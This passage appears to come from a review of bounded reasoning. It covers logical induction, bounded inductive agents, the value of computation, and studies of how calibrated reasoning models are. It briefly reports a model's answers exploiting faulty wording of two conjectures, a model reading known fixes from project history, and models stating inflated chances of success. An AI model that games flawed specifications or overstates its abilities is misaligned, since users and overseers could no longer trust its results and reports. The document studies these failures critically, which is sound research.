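| PA has no contradiction within N symbols | PA plus "PA is consistent" | About log N |
| PA plus "PA is consistent" has no contradiction within N symbols | PA | Not polynomial in N, if a conjecture of Pudlák's is right |

In the second row, the extra axiom covers every N, so we only need to substitute the number. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) also states the conjecture in the third row. According to Pudlák, proving the conjecture would be extremely difficult because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

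An agent that searches PA proofs of at most k symbols can therefore establish Con(N) only if N is at most k^(1/ε). It reaches no conclusion about Con(N) for larger N, even if it has searched for years without finding a contradiction.

### How a logical inductor prices the same statement

A logical inductor doesn't have this limit. Take the sentences Con(2ⁿ), one for each day n. Every proof of the nth sentence has at least 2^(εn) symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, so a deductive process that releases proofs of at most n symbols by day n won't reach it until long after day n. But the sentences are all theorems and are easy to list, so the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1. The same holds if we replace 2ⁿ with any computable function, however fast it grows, or replace PA with any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories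 stronger than PA.

A much simpler rule, which assumes that every theory is consistent until a contradiction appears, would also pass this test. A logical inductor does better on inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

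A logical inductor's probability for "PA is consistent" doesn't approach 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove it. The inductor can therefore be nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any given number of symbols, without becoming certain that there is no such proof of any length.

As with the inductor's other guarantees, there are no deadlines, so it could give Con(1,000) a price of 0 today.

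### Prices for sentences about prices

A program calculates a logical inductor's prices, so PA can express sentences about them. Suppose φₙ is an efficient list of sentences, and for each n we form the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". As n grows, the inductor's price on day n for the nth of these new sentences approaches 1 where the sentence is true and 0 where it is false. The exceptions are cases where the price of φₙ is within a small margin of 0.6 or 0.7, and that margin shrinks to zero as n grows.

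Self-referential sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8" made continuous orders necessary. The inductor's price for this sentence on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows, because traders would profit if the price were repeatedly well below or well above 0.8.

Each sentence's truth then depends on whether its price is just below 0.8, a difference too small for any trader to exploit. The fraction of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again.

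A proof search has no comparable way to handle such sentences. The program that searches for a proof of its own defection finds none within its budget, and the failed search doesn't indicate how likely the sentence is to be true.

### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor's price for a sentence on day n also approaches the price it expects to assign on a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. The expected price is the average of the possible later prices, weighted by how likely the inductor considers each of them. Suppose it will have worked out a certain digit of π by the later day, so its price for "the digit is a 7" will then be close to 1 or 0. If on day n it gives a probability of 0.1 to the price being close to 1 and 0.9 to it being close to 0, the expected price is about 0.1, which should also be its price on day n.

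A logical inductor can't keep expecting its probabilities to rise. If it could predict that a sentence with probability 0.3 today would have probability 0.8 later, it would have to learn to assign 0.8 to such sentences right away.

The inductor also treats its later prices as reliable evidence. Suppose it assigns a 20% probability to its later price for φ being above 0.95. It should then assign a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to this happening and φ being true. Its probability for φ, conditional on the later price being above 0.95, should therefore be at least 95%, even if its current price for φ is low.

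Self-referential sentences complicate this. If φ is "my later price for this sentence is below 0.5", then a later price of 0.5 or more would make φ false, so the inductor should not trust such a price. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. A logical inductor's trust in itself is less restricted, since it can trust its later confidence in sentences it now considers unlikely. This trust is approximate, though, and the theorems guarantee it only in the limit.

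### Verdicts and expectations about an opponent

*Math for AI safety* points out that FairBotₖ either proves within its budget that its opponent cooperates or it doesn't. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before any proof is available, and a logical inductor can provide it as the price it assigns to the sentence "the opponent cooperates".

In the unsettled match, the opponent cooperates with FairBotₖ for every k, and a finite calculation can prove each case. The sentences stating this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on are easy to list, so a logical inductor's price for the kth sentence on day k approaches 1 as k grows, whether or not FairBotₖ can find a proof within k symbols.

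But a high probability that its opponent will cooperate doesn't protect an agent as a proof does. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it, whereas an agent that cooperates whenever this probability is above 0.9 might.

Two copies of this second agent could also both cooperate or both defect. They cooperate if both give "the other copy cooperates" a price near 1, and defect if both give it a price near 0. The prices are accurate in either case, so traders can't profit by betting against them. By contrast, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots with large enough budgets.

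## Acting before a proof is found, and choosing what to work out

An agent often has to act before it has a proof. Suppose someone offers to sell it, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. An agent with a step budget can derive neither "the digit is 7" nor its negation, and its logic doesn't give it a probability for either. It needs a further rule to decide whether to buy.

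### Two simple rules for betting on a digit

One rule is to refuse every bet whose outcome the agent can't derive. This prevents losses on such bets, but the agent also misses good ones. Suppose it gets the same offer for 1,000 different remote digits, about a tenth of which are 7s. Buying all the tickets would cost $5,000 and return about $10,000, so refusing forgoes a profit of about $5,000. The agent may even refuse a certain profit. If someone sells ten tickets on one digit, one for each possible value, at $9 each, the set costs $90 and pays $100 whatever the digit is. The agent may be able to derive in a few steps that exactly one ticket wins, but if it judges the tickets one at a time, it refuses all ten.

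Sometimes an agent can't refuse both options. In an example from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, it must choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The cautious rule favours the sure payment, which seems right if the digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. But the rule would also favour a sure 0.1 over the digit, and if both payments depended on remote digits, it wouldn't favour either.

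The other simple rule is to treat the possible cases as equally likely. With ten cases, one for each digit, the agent values the ticket at $10 and buys it for $5. But the agent can just as easily derive that the digit either is or isn't a 7, which gives two cases and a value of $50. If it then bought 1,000 tickets at $40 each, it would pay $40,000 and get back about $10,000.

Using the most detailed list of cases doesn't always help. Suppose an agent bets on the first digit of 2^m for 1,000 consecutive values of m, all too large for it to work out the digit. The digit can be anything from 1 to 9, so the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/9. For each m, it sells a $12 ticket that pays $100 if the first digit is 1. About 30.1% of the powers of 2 begin with 1, so it takes in $12,000 and pays out about $30,100. It could have avoided the loss by looking at small powers, since three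 of the first ten (16, 128 and 1,024) begin with 1.

### Why a price isn't yet a choice

A logical inductor learns from examples like these, and its prices for remote digits approach 0.1 if the digits look random. For a simple bet, the agent can then compare the ticket's price with its own price for the sentence. This works because the digit doesn't depend on what the agent does. In general, an agent has to estimate the result of each action open to it, including the ones it won't take. *Logical Induction* presents its theory as only a first step towards models of rational behaviour.

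An agent can keep choosing the worse action if it follows the obvious rule, which is to use the prices to calculate the expected reward given each action and take the action with the highest. Garrabrant pointed out this problem in 2017. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and the prices give an expected reward of $5 for taking the $5 and nothing for taking the $10. The agent takes the $5. A trader who bet that taking the $10 would bring nothing loses no money, because the bet was conditional on an action that the agent didn't take. The trader can make the same bet the next day, and nobody can profit by correcting the prices. With some logical inductors, the agent would therefore take the $5 forever.

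If the agent took each action at random in 1% of rounds, it would settle some of these conditional bets, and the trader would run out of money. But it would sometimes have to take actions it expects to be disastrous. The results could also mislead it when its reward depends on someone else's prediction of its choice, since a random choice is harder to predict than a deliberate one.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

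*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, is intended as a theory of rational choice that doesn't require randomness. It defines rewards only for the options the agent actually takes. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite list of options. In every round it picks an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims only for the best reward in the current round.

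The theory compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in that round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the limit, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
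2. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it has also tested that hypothesis by taking the options it recommended in some set of rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in those rounds minus the total it promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, and a payment equal to a new remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits look random, 1,000 tests pay about 500 in total, compared with the promised 490. Its record keeps rising, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. Other hypotheses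 also recommend the digit but promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The general theorem is that if an efficient program can pick out an option that is guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount in each round, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. So if the agent can always decline to bet, a bookie can't keep taking money from it. A second theorem extends this to options whose payments look random around an average that an efficient program can calculate.

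The theory also handles problems that a logically omniscient agent can't. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem and 0 if it chooses B. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance, but if it knew it would choose A, then B would be worth 1 and it would choose B, and if it knew it would choose B, then B would be worth 0 and it would choose A. A boundedly rational inductive agent gets 0 whenever it takes B, while a hypothesis that recommends A and estimates its reward at 0.5 is always correct. The agent therefore learns to take A almost every time.

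Researchers who study learning often aim instead to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's reward and what the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where this is a bad goal. If the agent always takes the first of two options, it gets 0.75, and the second would have given 1. If it always takes the second, both options give 0.25, so its regret falls to 0 but it gets only a third as much reward.

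### An auction that satisfies the criterion

The paper constructs such an agent using an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses that bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over all rounds, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have lost its allowance by promising more than it delivered, so its record falls without limit. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which grows slowly enough that the average per round goes to 0.

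The size of the allowance affects how quickly the agent learns. Suppose the first hypothesis always recommends an option that pays 0.4, and only the tenth recommends an option that pays 0.5. The tenth can't win until it has saved more than 0.4, which takes about 10^17 rounds. If the allowance shrank in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, this would take only about 430 rounds, but the bound on the agent's average overestimate over the first 1,000 rounds would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.1. The criterion permits either choice because it concerns only what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

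The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses, whereas the logical induction algorithm is far slower than its traders. But the agent can't run within the hypotheses' time limit. If it did, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

Like a logical inductor, the agent may behave badly for an arbitrarily long but finite time. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent the best way to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any problem it might face. They also leave open whether a stronger criterion could make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

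### Two such agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each trying only to do well in the current round. With Critch's payoffs, an agent can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting. The paper proves that for any outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents comes as close to it as we like. Mutual cooperation is one such outcome, since it gives each player 2 points.

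In rough outline, the proof has both agents always estimate that they will get 1.5 points. They both cooperate in 98% of rounds. In the other 2%, which they pick at random, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.5 points while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 points gets only 1 in each test, so its record falls by 2 and the agent can keep rejecting it. It would have earned the full 3 points in an ordinary round, but the criterion lets the agent decide when to run its tests. Each agent earns at least 1.96 points on average, which is more than it estimated.

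This is striking because several standard learning rules always end in defection. But the two agents in the proof are designed together and share their random choices, so the result doesn't show that separately built agents would cooperate. Other pairs satisfy the criterion but defect in about 90% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, earning about 1.1 points each. As with two agents that act on a logical inductor's prices, the theory doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

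### Which inferences should an agent make?

An agent with a budget of four inferences also has to choose which four to make. The step-bounded framework doesn't help with this choice because, as Berto and Jago object, it describes only what an agent can infer.

Skipper and Bjerring's reply that an agent's abilities limit its obligations relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which they admit is a big "if". Even if the principle is right, it only excuses agents from inferences they cannot make and does not require them to make any.

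Their other reply, that an agent shouldn't fill its mind with trivial conclusions, draws on a 1986 warning by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. From "it is raining" one can infer "it is raining or snowing", "it is raining or the moon is square", and so on for every sentence in the language. Skipper and Bjerring compare drawing conclusions to gathering evidence. Someone who collected every available piece of evidence would end up with a pile of junk, and they don't think it is the job of formal epistemology to specify which pieces to collect.

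As Harman points out, agents needn't make every inference they can, but some inferences still seem to be required. Someone who sees heavy snow and is about to go out should work out that she needs a jacket, because a decision depends on it. In Bjerring and Skipper's test of competence, someone asks the agent about a particular conclusion, so it knows where to direct its reasoning. An agent that isn't asked has to decide for itself which questions to work on.

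The comparison with evidence may even help Berto and Jago, because decision theory has a method for deciding which evidence is worth gathering, based on how much it would improve one's decisions. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) applies the same idea to information gained by thinking. Skipper and Bjerring could answer that this belongs to decision theory, not epistemology, but an agent with limited computation needs some such method.

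### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in the early 1990s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

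Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if a certain digit of π is a 7 is on sale for $12, and this time the digit is close enough to calculate, at a cost of $1. If the agent's credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, the ticket is worth $10 to it, so without calculating it would decline and gain nothing. If it calculates first, it has a 0.1 chance of finding a 7 and making $88, which is worth $8.80 on average. The calculation is therefore worth $8.80 − $1 = $7.80. Other credences give different answers:

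| Credence that the digit is a 7 | Expected gain without calculating | Expected gain after calculating, before its cost | Value of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0 | $0.88 | −$0.12 |
| 0.1 | $0 | $8.80 | $7.80 |
| 0.5 | $38 | $44 | $5 |
| 0.95 | $83 | $83.60 | −$0.40 |

The agent needs a credence about the result before it has computed it. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms already has credence 1 or 0, so the calculation never improves its decision and always wastes $1. A step-bounded logic without credences gives the agent no number to use. In 1977, I. J. Good called time-limited credences "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that they can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying those laws takes computation.

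The agent also needs to estimate how long the computation will take. If the computation has a 20% chance of finishing within the budget, the expected improvement falls from $8.80 to $1.76, and the net value to $0.76. Logical induction gives little help here because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out, it doesn't provide usable estimates of how much computation a task will need.

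Finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable, so programs often value each computation as if the agent will act immediately after it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes this as the myopic value of computation. It can be badly wrong when a result takes several steps. Suppose calculating the digit takes ten stages that cost 10 cents each, and only the last one reveals anything about the digit. The first stage alone doesn't improve the decision, so its myopic value is −$0.10 and the agent never starts, although the whole calculation is worth $7.80. An agent working through the implication chain would face the same problem if only p10 mattered to its decision.

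The myopic method still works well for some tasks. *Selecting Computations* (2012) applies this kind of reasoning to programs that choose a move in a game by simulating possible continuations. Each simulation gives some evidence about which move is best. Programs that chose their simulations myopically outperformed ones that didn't reason about their own computations.

Russell and colleagues also proposed comparing whole programs instead of single computations. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine does better. This moves the problem from the agent to its designer, and finding the best program is generally hard.

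An agent could also learn which computations are worthwhile. The definition of a boundedly rational inductive agent allows an option such as "calculate the digit, then decide whether to buy", with the cost of the calculation subtracted from the reward. A hypothesis could recommend this option and specify a reward, and the agent would test whether the option yielded that reward. The agent wouldn't have to calculate the value of the computation in advance, but it would need many similar decisions to learn from, and it would count only the benefits that arrived in the same round.

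## How confident AI systems are in claims they have not proved

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Users can often limit the length of this chain, usually in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Programs that search for formal proofs may have a time limit instead. Both limits resemble a step budget n, but a token isn't an application of a rule in R, and a step in a chain of thought can be wrong.

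### Tokens and inference steps

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) reports three attempts by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1 with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Any such factor is 1 more than a multiple of 16, so the first two candidates are 17 and 97, and 17 fails. Dividing 2019 by 97 leaves 79. Squaring the remainder and dividing by 97 again, three times in a row, leaves 33, 22 and then 96. So 2019⁸ leaves 96 when divided by 97, which means 97 divides 2019⁸ + 1 and is the answer.

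One attempt found the correct answer, 97, in 1,478 tokens. Another got 13 instead of 33 in a calculation, so it wrongly rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third tested small primes one by one and was still working on 43 when it reached the token limit. An agent that reasons from true premises by sound rules can only succeed or run out of steps, but a reasoning model can also finish with a false belief it didn't start with.

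Jiang and colleagues use past attempts to estimate how likely each of the three outcomes is for a new question at any token budget. An agent needs such estimates to decide which computations are worth running, and logical induction doesn't supply them. Using the estimates to choose a model and budget for each competition problem made the average cost 53% lower than with a strong baseline, at assumed token prices. The share of questions answered correctly within the budget was 96.4%, compared with 97.3% for the baseline.

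In a step-bounded logic, an agent allowed more steps can still derive everything it could before, but a language model allowed more reasoning may fail tasks it used to solve. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at several settings of reasoning effort. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "extra high" on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. However, they ran each task only once per setting. In a separate check with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce, so higher effort may not have made any task harder. By contrast, n-entailment is deterministic, so an agent that can derive p4 in four steps can always do so.

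Effort settings aren't caps either. An agent with a budget of ten steps that needs only four uses four, but Sun and colleagues found that models spend more at higher effort settings even on easy tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Raising a model's effort setting can also change its method. In one set of programming tasks, the models could read each project's history and sometimes the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. A model that looks up an answer gains a premise instead of drawing an inference, so a token count combines the tokens used to gather evidence with those used to reason.

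Even within one attempt, further reasoning can lose a correct answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates how accurate six open models would be if they had to answer at various points in their chains of thought. Their final accuracy was 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points below its estimated peak. The highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so a practical stopping rule would probably gain less than this. Still, losing correct answers through further reasoning contrasts with Bjerring and Skipper's model, where reasoning only adds beliefs.

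### Systems that must produce a checked proof

A system comes closer to the deductive model if it must output a proof in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules. Mistakes in the chain of thought can then waste computation, but they can't produce a false theorem. If the system stores its accepted proofs, giving it more computation never removes any.

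The match still isn't exact, because n counts the steps in a finished derivation, while the system uses most of its tokens looking for one. A system with enough tokens to write out a ten-step proof may never find it.

The checker also guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended question. This mismatch occurred repeatedly in the most detailed study so far of how well an AI system predicts what it can prove.

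### The 100-conjecture study

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces using differential equations. Half were to be little known and half fairly well known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one in one or two focused sessions. On August 12, 2026, it gave each conjecture a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. The same model family then worked on all of them until September 1, with web search, computing tools and several copies running in parallel.

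Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the conjectures:

- Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts. The model had found two of these itself while preparing the list, and other researchers had published the other six.
- Two had faulty wording, which the model's answers exploited. One statement allowed a parameter to be 0, which made its main equation true of everything and a counterexample easy to find.
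- Three weren't clear true-or-false questions.

For the remaining 87, the model's mean stated chance of success was 0.617, so it should have solved about 54. It solved nine, or 10.3%:

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

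The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by assigning every conjecture a probability of 0.5, and about 0.09 by assigning each one 0.103, though nobody could have known that figure in advance. The expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and actual success rates, was 0.513.

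The model was better at ranking the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.714). But five of the nine successes came from two arguments, one of which settled two related conjectures and the other three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the conjectures in related groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing.

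The model often mistook a reduction for a proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance of showing that a certain surface has "index four", but it proved only that this would follow from two explicit inequalities, which it never proved. In terms of the implication chain, it was confident of q after deriving p→q but not p.

All nine solutions have Lean proofs, but some assume geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain, so mathematicians have to vouch for those facts. To check that the formal statements matched the original conjectures, one model translated them back into English and another compared the translations with the originals. In an earlier draft, this check caught a missing condition without which one theorem would have applied to nothing.

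### What selection does to the result

The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or above. Discarding the others wouldn't make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because its claims at 0.6 would still come true 60% of the time. But if the model's estimates are noisy, searching a large literature for conjectures that look solvable will turn up many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The study therefore shows that the model was overconfident about conjectures it had picked as promising. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident about conjectures that someone else picked, or about those it would rate below 0.5. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this selection by evaluating models on a random sample of conjectures.

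The budget wasn't fixed either, and Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many tokens, attempts or parallel copies the model used on each conjecture. If it used more on the conjectures it rated highly, this could explain some of its success in ranking them. Models released since the study may solve more of the conjectures and forecast their own success differently.

### Forecasting success and believing a claim

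The model forecast its own success rather than the truth of each conjecture, and the two probabilities can be very different. Someone may be 95% confident that a conjecture is true but give themselves a 5% chance of proving it. They could sensibly assign a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, though the chance of settling the question is practically zero.

The model gave a credence that it could derive the conjecture φ or its negation within its budget, which step-bounded logic writes as "⟨n⟩Bφ or ⟨n⟩B¬φ". This claim is definite only if n is fixed. The calibration theorem for logical inductors is about the probabilities they assign to sentences that proofs eventually settle, such as φ, so the study doesn't test it. The theorem could apply to forecasts of success if the program and its budget were fixed, because a finite calculation would then settle whether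 the program succeeds.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, make a similar distinction within a single answer. They treat a model's confidence before it starts to think as an estimate of how often it solves questions like this one, and its confidence after answering as an estimate of how likely this particular answer is to be right. They trained models to give both numbers, comparing the first with the success rate over several attempts and the second with the result of a single attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, this roughly halved a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error compared with the best method that used a single number.

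If a model is asked for the 100th digit of π, answers 9, and then states its confidence, that confidence is a credence in "the digit is 9". Studies that ask for confidence after an answer can therefore bear on the calibration theorem, but those that ask beforehand measure the model's expectation of success instead. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before they tried it, with no reasoning allowed. Every model overestimated its success rate.

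### More thinking about questions of fact

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They gave it 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, without the experts' confidence labels, and asked it to guess whether each label was "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". In a second test, it guessed how confident experts were that various substances and activities cause cancer.

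On the climate statements, the model's ratings were on average 6% too confident with no thinking and 21.3% too confident with 384 tokens of thinking. On the cancer hazards, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. These budgets are far below the maximum, and accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily over the full range. On the climate statements, it was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0%, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

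An answer in these tests is correct if it matches the experts' label, whether or not the statement is true, so the study doesn't measure calibration in the theorem's sense. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked information, not reasoning. But the IPCC reports print the label right after the statement, so the model may have found the label there.

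In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of people in a country with high blood pressure, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. At higher effort the models gave wider ranges, but these didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

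Such figures don't follow from what the models already believe, however long they reason. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" in one chain of thought, without any new information. The answer was wrong. The theorem doesn't cover questions like these unless the deductive process also releases the relevant facts.

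### More thinking about questions that calculation settles

The theorem covers mathematical questions, but no benchmark can test it fully, because it concerns an infinite list of sentences and a reasoner that learns from those already settled. A benchmark has finitely many questions, and most models don't learn from one question to the next.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open reasoning models with versions that don't use long chains of thought. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including on mathematics. Their calibration also improved steadily as Yoon and colleagues let the chain of thought run longer before cutting it off. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that on tasks with several correct solutions, longer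 chains of thought lowered models' confidence and made it more accurate.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a benefit that levels off. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Only 50 of the 200 questions were mathematical, and the scores cover all of them. One example is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result, which gives 4 × 21.35…, or 85. The others included questions that no reasoning could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores also improve when a model simply gets more answers right, so these figures don't isolate calibration.

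*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracks how the probability that an open vision-language model would give its eventual answer to a mathematics question changed as it reasoned. On average, this probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so the increase did not indicate which answers to trust. Some rise is natural, because a model tends to end up with whichever answer its reasoning favours.

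The closest test to assigning probabilities to unproved sentences may be one in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), where models fill in missing parts of proofs. The average calibration error was 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. In some confidence ranges the error was much larger, up to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1. The test doesn't vary the reasoning budget, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would improve calibration.

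Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that a model's calibration error first falls and then rises as it reasons for longer. Their results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions don't fit this. The error was 0.044 with no reasoning, rose to 0.104 with a little, then fell to 0.050 with a medium amount and 0.015 with the most.

The figures can't all be right, either. Calibration error averages the size of each group's gap between confidence and accuracy, so overconfident and underconfident groups don't cancel out, and the error can't be smaller than the overall gap. With the most reasoning, the model's average confidence was about 0.98 and its accuracy 0.74, so the error must have been at least 0.24, not the reported 0.015. Fewer than half the responses were usable, too. The study is therefore not good evidence for any relationship between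 reasoning and calibration.

### Training models to be less confident

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why models stay overconfident even when developers train against it. The three open models in the study gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. One common training method gives the model a reward of z − (c − z)², where c is its stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer gets about −0.90 at confidence 0.95 and −0.04 at 0.2. This should train the model to state lower confidence when it is less likely to be right.

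But the model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Wang and colleagues prove that if it states a single value with probability 1 − ε, the total training signal for changing how often it states each value is at most 2ε. A model that almost always reports 0.95 therefore gets almost no signal to report anything else. To fix this, they add an earlier stage of training on examples whose confidence values cover the whole range. On problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a budget of 10,000 tokens, this cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 22.71% to 10.97%. The error was also lower at every other budget they tested, with about the same accuracy.

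Logical inductors avoid this problem because every efficient trader eventually joins the market, with a weight fixed in advance. If an efficient rule can pick out a group of sentences that are overpriced at 0.95, some trader will keep selling them and push the price down, even if the inductor has never priced such sentences lower before.

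## Using bets to test AI systems' credences for consistency

Measuring calibration requires knowing which claims turned out to be true. Nobody knows this yet for an unsettled conjecture or a forecast about next year, but we can still check whether a model's credences are consistent with each other. If it has credence 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, those credences are incoherent whether or not the claim is true.

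Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model that is right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60% confidence in every answer. But it would then give 60% to each of two mutually exclusive answers.

### Earlier consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of test for systems that humans can't reliably grade. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. They could tell something was wrong without knowing the right evaluation or decision.

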